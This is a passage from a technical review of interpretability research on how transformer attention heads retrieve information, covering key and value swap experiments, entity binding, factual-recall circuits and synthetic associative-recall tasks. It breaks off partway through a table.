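Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, ran the best-known form of this test on seven open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, three of them from the Llama family. They paired each factual prompt with a counterfactual one that had the same number of tokens and a similar structure, but a different answer. A made-up example is "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Prado is in the city of". While a model processed the factual prompt, they replaced the keys, the values or both with those from the counterfactual prompt, and they stopped intervening once the model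 had produced its first token.

With the partner's values, the models gave the partner's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) of cases. With both the partner's keys and values, they did so in 100% of cases. With the partner's keys alone, they didn't switch to the partner's answer, but they answered the factual prompt correctly in only about 30% to 40% of cases. Dinh and colleagues conclude that values store the content and keys index it, and they compare the effect of the key swap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

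The 100% result is close to a mathematical certainty. Suppose both prompts end in the same token and the swap covers every layer. In the first layer, the query at the last position is the same for both prompts, because it depends only on that token and its position. With the partner's keys and values, each head therefore produces the same output as in the partner's run. The second layer then starts from the same vector as in that run, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. The model has to give the partner's answer, and a network with random weights would do the same. Dinh and colleagues didn't single out particular heads or layers, so this argument applies to their experiment wherever the last tokens match.

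The value swap is more informative, but it doesn't keep attention fixed. After the first layer, the last position contains information from the partner's prompt, and later heads compute their queries from that position. The answer could change partly because those heads attend to different positions. Dinh and colleagues measured answers, logits and perplexity, which can't show whether this happened.

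The key swap couldn't have redirected the models as the table predicts, because the Louvre prompt mentions no second museum. Keys from another prompt can only match the queries less well. Keys from an unrelated text might have lowered accuracy as much, and that comparison would show how much of the loss comes from general disruption. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Paris" either, so the fact has to come from the weights, and the experiment tests recall of trained facts more than lookup of a pair in the text.

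In a second experiment, Dinh and colleagues tried to find the words that serve as retrieval cues. They took passages from well-known novels that the models could continue word for word. In a few heads, they zeroed the keys of keywords, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. This damaged recall more than zeroing the keys of the same number of random words in most models, but not in the two Llama 2 models. The effect was especially strong in OLMo 2, where they zeroed the keys in every head rather than just a few.

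A word with a zero key still receives attention, so they are mistaken to treat a zero key as equivalent to no attention. The key produces a score of 0, and the softmax gives that score a share of the weight. If the other tokens score −3, the zeroed word gets about 20 times as much weight as each of them. To stop a head from reading a word, one has to set its score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. But this removes the word's value from the output along with its key, so recall could fail because the value is missing rather than the key.

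### Swaps and blocks in single heads

In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) tested ALBERT on pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't available". The hidden word refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second. For one head in one layer at a time, they swapped the query, key, value or output between the two sentences and measured how much the odds between the names shifted.

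In 23 of the 64 heads, swapping the output had a significant effect somewhere in the sentence. Different vectors mattered in different heads. In heads 8 and 11, swapping the value at the last word ("successful" or "available") changed the prediction, which suggests these heads carry information about that word to other positions. Other heads pass it on to the two names. In the last layer, swapping head 60's keys at the names shifted the choice between them. This resembles the key swap in the table because the names are the same in both sentences and only the information marking one of them as the answer changes.

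As a control, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped whole layer vectors between sentences that ended in synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available". These swaps had no significant effect, so the earlier effects weren't due simply to a different word. In another version, only the verb ("weren't" or "wasn't") showed which name was meant, and information took a more direct route from the verb to the hidden word. The main weakness is that ALBERT got both sentences right in only 31.5% of the 200 pairs. The tests of individual heads cover 58 pairs.

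Blocking, a simpler intervention, stops a head from reading particular positions. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) applied it to Qwen3-14B while the model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The prompt listed all 5,651 candidate codes, and the model wrote each code by choosing one token at a time.

Head 11 in layer 30 affects the model's choice between a code and a similar one the model mentioned earlier. It gives 33% of its attention to the earlier mentions, compared with 2% for random heads. Blocking its attention to them removed its entire effect on the choice. Head 21 in layer 28 attends to the part of the list that contains the chosen group of codes, and blocking that part removed 70% of its effect. For both heads, blocking other, matched positions removed none of the effect.

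This is good evidence that the heads' influence comes from the text they attend to. It doesn't show which features of the keys determine where the heads attend or what information the heads take from the values, because blocking a position removes both its key and its value. When Saha Roy edited the earlier mention out of the text, the model's preference for its chosen code fell, with no detectable difference between replacing the mention with filler and replacing it with another code. The head may not be using the identity of the earlier code. The model's codes also agreed poorly with the correct ones (F1 = 0.168), so these results explain how the model made choices that were often wrong.

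### Changing the query instead

A third kind of swap changes what the model looks up and leaves the stored keys and values alone. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into the run on another prompt with a different story and question. If the first prompt's question is about the city and the second prompt's story is about Bob in Paris, the model should answer "Paris", even if the second prompt's question is about something else.

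The result depended on the layer. In Pythia-2.8b, a swap before layer 13 had no effect, and the model answered the second prompt. When the swap came after layer 27, the model gave the first prompt's answer, which it had apparently already retrieved. Around layers 15 and 16, it answered the first question about the second story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor repeated this with 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 sets of retrieval tasks that included translation and code. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the answer combining the first prompt's question with the second prompt's text got at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives the correct answer.

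They also ran the model on a prompt containing the second story followed by the first question, and compared this with the swapped run. In Pythia-2.8b, the later components' attention patterns and direct effects on the output differed by less than 12%, so the model seems to use its normal retrieval process in the swapped run. But the swapped vector affects every later head and feed-forward layer, so the experiment doesn't show which head does the lookup.

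In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) traced the query more closely in hybrid models. Most layers in these models use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a growing store of keys and values, and only a few use ordinary softmax attention. The prompts contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first becomes available at layer 19, a softmax layer that Zeng and colleagues call the reader.

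They took only the last-position output of the three linear layers just before the reader and moved it between prompts with the same pairs but different questions. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. This never happened when they moved the output of any other group of linear layers, or the same layers' output at the positions of the pairs.

To check whether the linear-attention layers affect the query or the keys, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the query and the keys separately without those layers. The reader gave the right pair the most weight in only about half of the prompts when the query was altered, but in every prompt when the keys were altered. The linear-attention layers therefore mainly build the query, which the softmax layer uses to find the pair. BERT, GPT-2 and Llama have no linear-attention layers, so something else must build their queries,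 but the lookup step is ordinary attention, which they also use.

### Binding by label

The box and bag example requires a model to keep track of which object belongs with which container. Researchers call this entity binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it in LLaMA 30B with short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model adds a label to each person and country, and that the two members of a pair get matching labels. For country a in pair k, the vector would be

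$$\Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where f_A(a) represents the country and b_A(k) is the label. People have an equivalent formula with labels of their own.

If this is right, it should be possible to swap the labels without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average vector for countries in the first pair from the average for countries in the second, which leaves the difference between the two labels. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, then did the same for people. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

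| Labels exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' | 0% | 3% |
| People's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the countries' labels is like swapping keys, because each country stays where it is but becomes linked to the other person. Swapping the people's labels as well makes the pairs match again, and the original answers return. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the label differences with random vectors, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% in every condition, so the reversals aren't just the result of disturbing the model.

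This is the clearest evidence that a trained model can store an item's address and its content as separable parts. However, it concerns the residual stream at whole tokens, not the keys and values of any single head. The model may also use other methods for other tasks, since Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which it bound the items directly, without labels.

### Content or order

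A label could depend on content, or it could just mean "first pair" or "second pair". Feng and Steinhardt tested whether position mattered by changing the positional signals so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to trade places. The answers hardly changed, apart from a gradual shift towards whichever country appeared later. They attribute this shift to a general bias because it didn't depend on the pairing.

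*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes a swap in which different ways of finding the answer lead to different words. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, then asks what Ann loves. The experiment copies the residual stream at the last position from the second prompt into the original, just before the layers that retrieve the answer.

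| What the moved vector specifies | Name of the mechanism | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the second pair | positional | jam |
| whatever goes with Ann | lexical | ale |
| the word "pie" itself | reflexive | pie |
| nothing that affects retrieval | – | tea |

In a longer prompt with 20 groups of three linked items, the positional mechanism determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there, and many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one the positional mechanism pointed to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that mixes all three mechanisms reproduced the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

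Only the lexical mechanism is lookup by content in the sense of the box and bag example. The positional mechanism can also use keys and values, but its keys hold an item's place in the order. The reflexive mechanism is closer to auto-association, because the query specifies the word that the head will return. The causal mask can make the reflexive mechanism necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later. If the question is "Who loves tea?", no head can find "Tim" by a key that encodes "tea". An earlier step has to work out that the answer is Tim, and a later head then attends to the name.

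Because "pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, the reflexive result could mean that the moved vector contains either a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to distinguish these possibilities and concluded that the vector contains a pointer.

Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters doesn't rule out a positional mechanism, because they changed only the explicit positional signals. If earlier layers had already encoded in the labels that Bob and Thailand form the second pair, changing the signals afterwards wouldn't undo it. Their texts also had only two pairs, so every pair was at the beginning or the end, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional mechanism to be reliable.

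### Position without position embeddings

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) shows that a test of this kind can easily miss positional information. The study used 800 invented phrases such as "The Cane Knee Lender", which GPT-2 small should abbreviate as "CKL". Eight of the model's 144 heads performed the task about as well as the full model. Four of these, named letter movers in the paper, attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. Their combined OV circuits confirm the copying, since a capital letter at the start of a word raises the probability of the same letter within an acronym.

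To predict the acronym's first letter, the heads have to find the first word without any earlier letters of the acronym to use as a cue. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position embeddings of the first and third words' capitals. They expected the main letter mover to switch its attention from one capital to the other, but its attention hardly changed.

The model had another source of positional information. In GPT-type models, tokens near the start of the text tend to give more attention weight to the first token, because they have fewer tokens they can attend to. The weight on the first token therefore indicates roughly how far into the text a position is. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped these weights between the first and third capitals in the heads where it mattered. This shifted the letter mover's attention far more than swapping the embeddings had. When they swapped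 both, the average prediction for the first letter changed to the third word's letter.

Predicting the second and third letters depended less on this signal. For these letters, the heads also use the letters the model has already written, and corrupting those hurt performance considerably. So the same heads rely on order at the start of an acronym and increasingly on content later. A successful value swap couldn't have revealed this change, because the values carry the letter in both cases.

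### How swaps mislead

A swap can redirect a head without changing the model's answer. In Granite 4.0 7B, another hybrid model, Zeng and colleagues found two readers. When they replaced the first reader's query information with that from another prompt, it gave 80% of its attention to the other prompt's pair. The answer changed in only 3% of cases, because the second reader still had the original query. Replacing the information for both readers changed the answer in every case. Someone who checked only the answers after the first swap would have wrongly concluded that the first reader does nothing.

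Removing a component can mislead in the same way. When Zeng and colleagues removed the linear layers before the reader in Qwen3.5-9B, the reader's attention to the right pair fell from 83% to 6%, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later readers recovered the answer. The smallest model in the same family had less redundancy, and its accuracy fell to 13%. Yamakoshi and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an effect that requires several heads to act together appears separately in the results for each head.

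Swaps also create states that no ordinary text would produce, such as a query from one prompt being compared with keys from another. A wrong answer can then mean that the swap disrupted the model's computation rather than redirected the lookup. The best safeguard is to predict a specific new answer, as most of these studies do, instead of just a loss of accuracy. It also helps to compare the swap with random vectors and with an ordinary prompt that should lead to the same state.

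Information present in both keys and values is harder to deal with. Suppose the value at "pen" also contains "box". Swapping the values would deliver "key, from the bag" to the last position, and later layers might discard it because the question is about the box. If they did, the model would still answer "pen", even though the head read and copied as the lookup account predicts.

Keys can also contain more than an address. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found heads that help retrieve the story's city only if it is a particular one. For example, head 9 in layer 22 does this for Cusco. If address and content were cleanly separated, the key would indicate only that this is the city, and the value would encode which city it is. But whether these heads read the city depends on which city it is, so the key must reflect some of the content.

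### What a decisive test would hold fixed

To test whether a head keeps the two kinds of information apart, one could take its keys or values from prompts that change only one kind. In "The bag holds the pen, the box holds the key", the containers have traded places and the objects haven't. In "The box holds the key, the bag holds the pen", only the objects have. The experimenter would run the original prompt about the box and replace the head's vectors at the two object positions:

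| Prompt that supplies the vectors | With its keys | With its values |
|---|---|---|
| Containers exchanged | attention moves; answer "key" | no change; answer "pen" |
| Objects exchanged | no change; answer "pen" | attention stays; answer "key" |

These predictions assume that the head looks things up by content. Unlike the predictions for swaps within one prompt, they don't follow from the formula, and the prediction in each cell can fail for a different reason. If the head attends by order, keys from the first prompt won't shift its attention, since the objects are still first and second. If its keys also encode the objects, as the Cusco head's seem to, keys from the second prompt will shift its attention. If its values also encode the containers, values from the first prompt will change its output.

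The test has to keep the original query and the attention weights of all other heads fixed, so that a swapped value can't change where any head attends. It also has to leave the first token unchanged, because the head may be using it as an attention sink. Heads that do the same job need the same replacement at the same time, or the unchanged heads will supply the old answer. The experimenter should separately record the head's attention, its own contribution to "pen" over "key", and the model's answer. The Granite result shows that the head's attention can change completely while the model's answer stays the same. None of the studies above makes all four comparisons for one head.

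## Factual recall: do heads retrieve facts or move them?

A language model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", although the prompt doesn't contain the word, so the fact must come from the model's weights. Suppose a head at "of" reads the position of "Tower" and writes "Paris" to the residual stream. Earlier layers may already have added "Paris" to the vector at "Tower", in which case the head only moves it. Or that vector may only identify the Eiffel Tower, in which case the head retrieves the fact, using its own OV matrix to link the tower to Paris.

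An attention map looks the same whether a head retrieves facts or moves them. The value swaps of Dinh and colleagues can't distinguish the two either, since the value determines the answer in both cases. The two differ in how many links the head has to store. A head that retrieves facts needs a link for every landmark, while a head that moves them needs only one per city. The link from "located in Paris" to "Paris" as the next word, for example, works for the Louvre and any other landmark in Paris.

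### Three steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact enters the computation. They ran a model on a factual prompt, then ran it again with the subject corrupted so it answered wrongly. In a third run, they restored single internal states from the first run to see which ones brought the correct answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, where feed-forward layers mattered at the last token of the subject and attention layers mattered at the last token of the prompt.

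In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention to find out how the fact gets from the subject's tokens to the last position. For each of GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They set the attention scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, then moved the window through the model. They repeated this for the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in the city of").

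Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. So the last position takes in the relation first and the subject later. Part of the 60% drop comes from blocking the attention sink, because the subject often includes the first token. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the drop was at most 40%.

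By the time the last position attends to the subject, the subject's vector encodes much more about the subject than it did at the input. Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the model's output matrix to see which words it would predict, and took the top 50. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's initial token vectors. Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share of words found in those paragraphs by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

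In the last step, the attention layers extract the answer. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the word an attention layer promoted most at the last position matched the model's prediction. The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one extraction.

| What the last position can't read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| The subject's last token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
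| The whole subject | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Everything except the first token | 0 | 0 |

Feed-forward layers also made extractions, in 31.3% of prompts for GPT-2 XL and 41% for GPT-J. Some extractions still occur when the last position can't attend to the subject, possibly because other positions had already copied information from it, a leak that Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

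### Looking for the fact in a head's weights

These counts cover whole attention layers, and they don't show whether a head moved the answer or supplied it. To look for facts stored in single heads, Geva and colleagues computed

$$G=E^{\top}W_{OV}\,E$$

for each head, where E holds one vector per token of the vocabulary. This is the same kind of table that Elhage and colleagues computed for one-layer models, with a row of output scores for each token the head might read. A head counts as storing a fact if the answer is among the ten highest entries in the row of any of the subject's tokens.

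To test the subject "iPod Classic", one sorts the roughly 50,000 entries in the "iPod" row of the matrix for head 3 of layer 37 in GPT-2 XL. The top tokens include "Macintosh", "iPod", "Mac", "Apple" and "MacBook", so by this test the head stores the link from iPod to Apple. A head that passed this test existed for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches were spread over 150 of the 1,200 heads. Seven heads each made extractions for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their matrices contained hundreds of links, such as Helsinki to Finnish.

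Some of these links are not facts about the subject. For the 17th-century theologian Philippus van Limborch, head 16 in layer 44 links the token "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam", as it would for any other Dutchman with "van" in his name. In the iPod example, "iPod" itself is among the top tokens, so the head may be copying its input, and "Apple" may appear because its vector is similar to that of "iPod". One could test this by checking how often the answer is among the ten tokens whose vectors are most similar to the subject's, without using any head.

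The test also uses the original token vectors, whereas a head in layer 37 reads vectors that 36 layers have already changed. In a more direct experiment, Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's vectors from much earlier in the model, before most of the enrichment. If the heads stored the facts, a vector that identified the subject should have been enough. Instead, the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell by up to 50%. Preventing the last position from reading the subject at all lowered it by 56%, from 68.2% to 30.2%, so the heads got little from the subject without enrichment. Some of the drop with early vectors may be due to disruption, because late heads never normally receive them.

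Even so, the heads do more than pass on a finished answer. When an attention layer extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words predicted by the subject's own vector. The heads brought it to the top from among everything else the vector contained. The vector could still have contained the fact despite the answer's low rank. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) cites Hernandez and colleagues (2023), who showed that a linear map can read such facts out of the enriched vector. A head's OV circuit is also a linear map, so it could be translating facts into the directions that predict words. Most of what these heads do is therefore closer to selecting and moving facts than to retrieving them from their own weights.

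### Partial answers that add up

In Geva and colleagues' account, the last position uses the relation as a query to pull the right attribute out of the subject's vector. Chughtai and colleagues found that this rarely happens in Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations and split each head's effect on the answer's score (its logit) by the tokens the head had read. They called a head a subject head if at least ten times as much of its effect came from the subject as from the relation, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head if it fell in between.

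| Component | What it promotes | Share of the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | facts about the subject, whatever the question | 18% |
| Relation heads | typical answers, whatever the subject | 24% |
| Mixed heads | both | 27% |
| Feed-forward layers at the last position | typical answers | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lowered the answer's score. More than half of the score comes from relation heads and feed-forward layers, which mostly raise the scores of all countries, or all sports, regardless of the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, performance didn't fall on average.

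Subject heads often promote attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Another, which specialises in countries, returns "Jordan" and "Nile" for him, evidently because of his surname. A third ranks "Swedish" above "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The basketball head does attend by content, since it gives less weight to athletes in other sports. But this means that its keys already reflect the answer, as the keys of the Cusco head in the same model seem to.

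A made-up example for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" shows how these parts can produce the right answer together:

| Source | France | Paris | Belgium | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability after the softmax | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |

Subject heads alone would leave France and Paris tied at 48% each. The sum favours France because only France is on both lists, and the softmax over the vocabulary then widens its lead. Pythia-2.8b's actual output is similar, with "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Additive recall may also explain some of the missing extractions in GPT-2 XL. The model answered at least a fifth of the prompts correctly even though no single attention or feed-forward layer put the right answer first.

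Chughtai and colleagues confirmed that the parts matter by cutting each one's direct path to the output, so that later layers couldn't compensate. For the country prompts, cutting off the subject heads raised the loss by 250%, and cutting off the relation heads raised it by 710%. How much each type of head matters depends heavily on the relation. For questions about sports, cutting off the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, and for questions about nutrients, cutting off the relation heads raised it by 11%.

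With such a sum, the model as a whole still performs hetero-association, because it receives a subject and a relation and returns the item that goes with them. But no single head has to match the full cue or return the full answer. The candidates compete in the softmax over possible next words, rather than in a softmax over stored patterns as in a modern Hopfield network. Subject heads could fairly be described as retrieving several things about the Eiffel Tower at once, with other components narrowing down the choice.

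A purely additive memory also has a limit that a proper lookup with a combined cue doesn't have. Write the score of answer a for subject s and relation r as

$$\text{score}(a\mid s,r)=f(s,a)+g(r,a)$$

Suppose Ann studied at Oxford and teaches at Leeds, while Bob studied at Leeds and teaches at Oxford. Changing the question from "studied at" to "teaches at" has to move Leeds ahead of Oxford for Ann and behind it for Bob. But the change affects only g in the sum, and g is the same for both people, so no choice of f and g gives the right answer to all four questions.

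To answer questions like those about Ann and Bob, a model must combine subject and relation before the final sum. One head could extract where people studied and another where they teach, with the relation deciding which of the two attends to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention worked this way, all concerned with countries. But their prompts hardly required such heads, because most asked for a clear-cut category, such as a sport or a country, and adding up two lists is usually enough to answer those. Questions like the ones about Ann and Bob would be a much better test of whether heads retrieve facts with a combined cue.

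Pythia-6.9b combines retrieving and moving facts in another way. One of its relation heads promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attends only to the relation. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had already copied the person's sport to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every person. Part of the answer therefore moves twice in this model, and an attention map of the last step does not show that it came from the subject.

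Models also tend to recall trained facts in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues argue that their circuit would explain this, because its parts enrich A and extract B, and training them does nothing for the opposite direction. They call this evidence indirect, but it fits a one-way lookup table better than Hopfield's auto-associative memory, which should recover the whole item from either half.

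### When the prompt contradicts the weights

When a prompt makes a false claim, the model can copy it or recall the true answer from training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied this with 62,992 prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and larger models did so more often overall. One would expect the frequency effect if memories were stored as sums of outer products, in which more frequent pairs are stronger.

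Yu and colleagues then looked for heads that consistently favoured one answer. In Pythia-1.4b they identified a memory head in layer 15, which favours the true capital, and an in-context head in layer 19, which favours the city in the prompt. They multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 and left its attention weights unchanged. Answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and true answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the memory head raised true answers only to 50%. Strengthening the in-context head increased answers from the prompt by 12%.

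The 86.2% figure overstates the memory head's normal effect. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its contribution, so that it lowers the true capital's score. This changes the output 1.7 times as much as removing the head would. The head is also specialized. Its OV matrix mainly promotes geographical words, and the same scaling failed on a dataset with many kinds of facts, where the model more often gave neither answer.

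A head can favour the true answer without storing it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the false answer 96% of the time. Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against the false answer, and removing both lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. These heads attend to "Google" and lower its score, rather than reading "iPhone" and writing "Apple". They promote "Apple" less than the average for their layers. Olsson and colleagues found similar heads, which locate the next token of a repeated text and make it less likely.

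Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by 5 after the softmax, so the weights no longer summed to 1. The share of true answers rose to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. The heads find a word in the prompt and suppress it; they don't store facts, though these results alone could suggest that they do. The model answers "Apple" because other components had already promoted it.

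This differs from the memory head of Yu and colleagues, which promotes the true capital directly. Ortu and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from their wider range of topics, the wording of the prompts or their more focused change to the attention weights. A head specialized in capitals would hardly show up in an average over thousands of prompts about companies, languages and sports, whereas a head that suppresses repetition would help with all of them.

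### How far the results carry over

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues and found a flaw in the data. GPT-2 small was supposed to recall the true answer to all 10,000 of its prompts, but it ranked that answer first for only 5,179. For the others, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that copying overrode recall. After correcting the prompt selection, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings in both original models.

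In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly favoured the false answer, but support for the true one was spread over many heads, with much less specialisation than in the older models. Rewording the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") markedly lowered the false answer's score. This would be expected if induction heads do much of the copying, since they rely on repeated text. In some subject areas, the subject's name already contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Word" contains the name of its maker. A head can then answer by copying from the prompt, without recalling anything.

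The role of the feed-forward layers seems better supported, although the evidence is mixed. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Blocking early feed-forward layers damaged recall in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, as Geva and colleagues' account predicts. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention layers also substantially damaged recall, and the paper concludes that these models store many of their facts in those layers.

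That conclusion may be too strong. "The Eiffel Tower" is several tokens long, and some head has to combine them at the last token before any layer can look up what the name refers to. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* offers this explanation for a strong effect of the earliest attention layers in GPT-J. If the explanation also applies to Qwen, blocking its earliest attention layers would ruin recall even if every fact were stored in the feed-forward layers. Another measurement in the comparison also weakens the conclusion. Severing selected attention layers had an effect of only 8.25% in Qwen and essentially none in the DeepSeek model, compared with 31.32% in GPT-2 XL. Testing single-token subjects would help settle the question, because no head needs to assemble their names.

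Late layers can also suppress a fact that the model has already recalled. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that the final layer suppressed correct answers in all the models it covers, from GPT-2 small to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. This happened without a false statement in the prompt, so suppression seems to be a normal part of how these models produce an answer.

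## Synthetic recall tasks: where lookup works and where it fails

In a synthetic recall task, the experimenter invents new key-value pairs for each sequence and puts them in the text, so the model can't have learned them in training. Researchers can then judge whether a head retrieves a pair without first having to find where the model stores it. They also know the right key, the right value and the number of competing pairs.

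### Several questions about one list

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced a widely used task of this kind, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Whenever a token has occurred earlier in the sequence, the model must output the token that followed it. In their example, the model reads the pairs

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and then the queries A, C, F, E and B, with a gap for the answer after each one:

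| Query | Position of the query | Position of the value | Distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| F | 15 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 17 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 19 | 4 | 15 | 3 |

A head that always read seven positions back would get three of the five answers right without comparing any keys.

Earlier versions of the task had a single query, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Gated convolutions, then a popular alternative to attention, solved these versions perfectly at most sequence lengths but did worse than attention on real text. At each position, a gated convolution weights earlier positions only by their distance, then multiplies the result by another function of the input. Training fixes those weights, so the model has to cover every distance at which a key might recur. An attention head computes its weights from the tokens,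 so it can read from 9 tokens back for one query and 15 for another.

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on MQAR, using sequences of 64 to 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved the task at every length with vectors of only 64 entries. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens.

Arora and colleagues also prove that attention can solve MQAR with a fixed number of layers at any sequence length, even without the softmax. Their construction gives every token its own orthogonal direction, so different keys never overlap and there are no near matches for the softmax to suppress. With 8,192 tokens in 64 dimensions, some keys must overlap, and it helps if the matching key scores well above the others.

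### How much recall matters in real text

To measure recall in real text, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large text collection. They looked at tokens that complete a pair of consecutive tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a text that mentions Tim Rice twice. They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, such as "of the", because a model can learn those during training. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the total, but on average they accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the other architectures.

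If ℓ is the attention model's average loss, ℓ′ the other model's, T the set of all tokens and r marks the recall tokens, the share of the gap is

$$\frac{|T_r|\,(\ell'_r-\ell_r)}{|T|\,(\ell'-\ell)}$$

Hyena, a gated convolution model with 158 million parameters, had a loss of 1.61 on recall tokens, against 0.77 for a 125-million-parameter attention model. Multiplying the difference of 0.84 by the recall tokens' 6.4% share of all tokens gives about 0.054, slightly more than the overall gap of 0.052. Recall therefore accounts for the whole gap, and Hyena did slightly better than attention on the remaining tokens. Among the gated models of this size and the next, recall accounted for 66% to 100% of the gap.

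These figures show where attention has an advantage, but a repeated pair doesn't prove that the model looked anything up. An experiment that added attention to a convolutional model gives better evidence. In three of the model's layers, attention could write its output only at selected tokens. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
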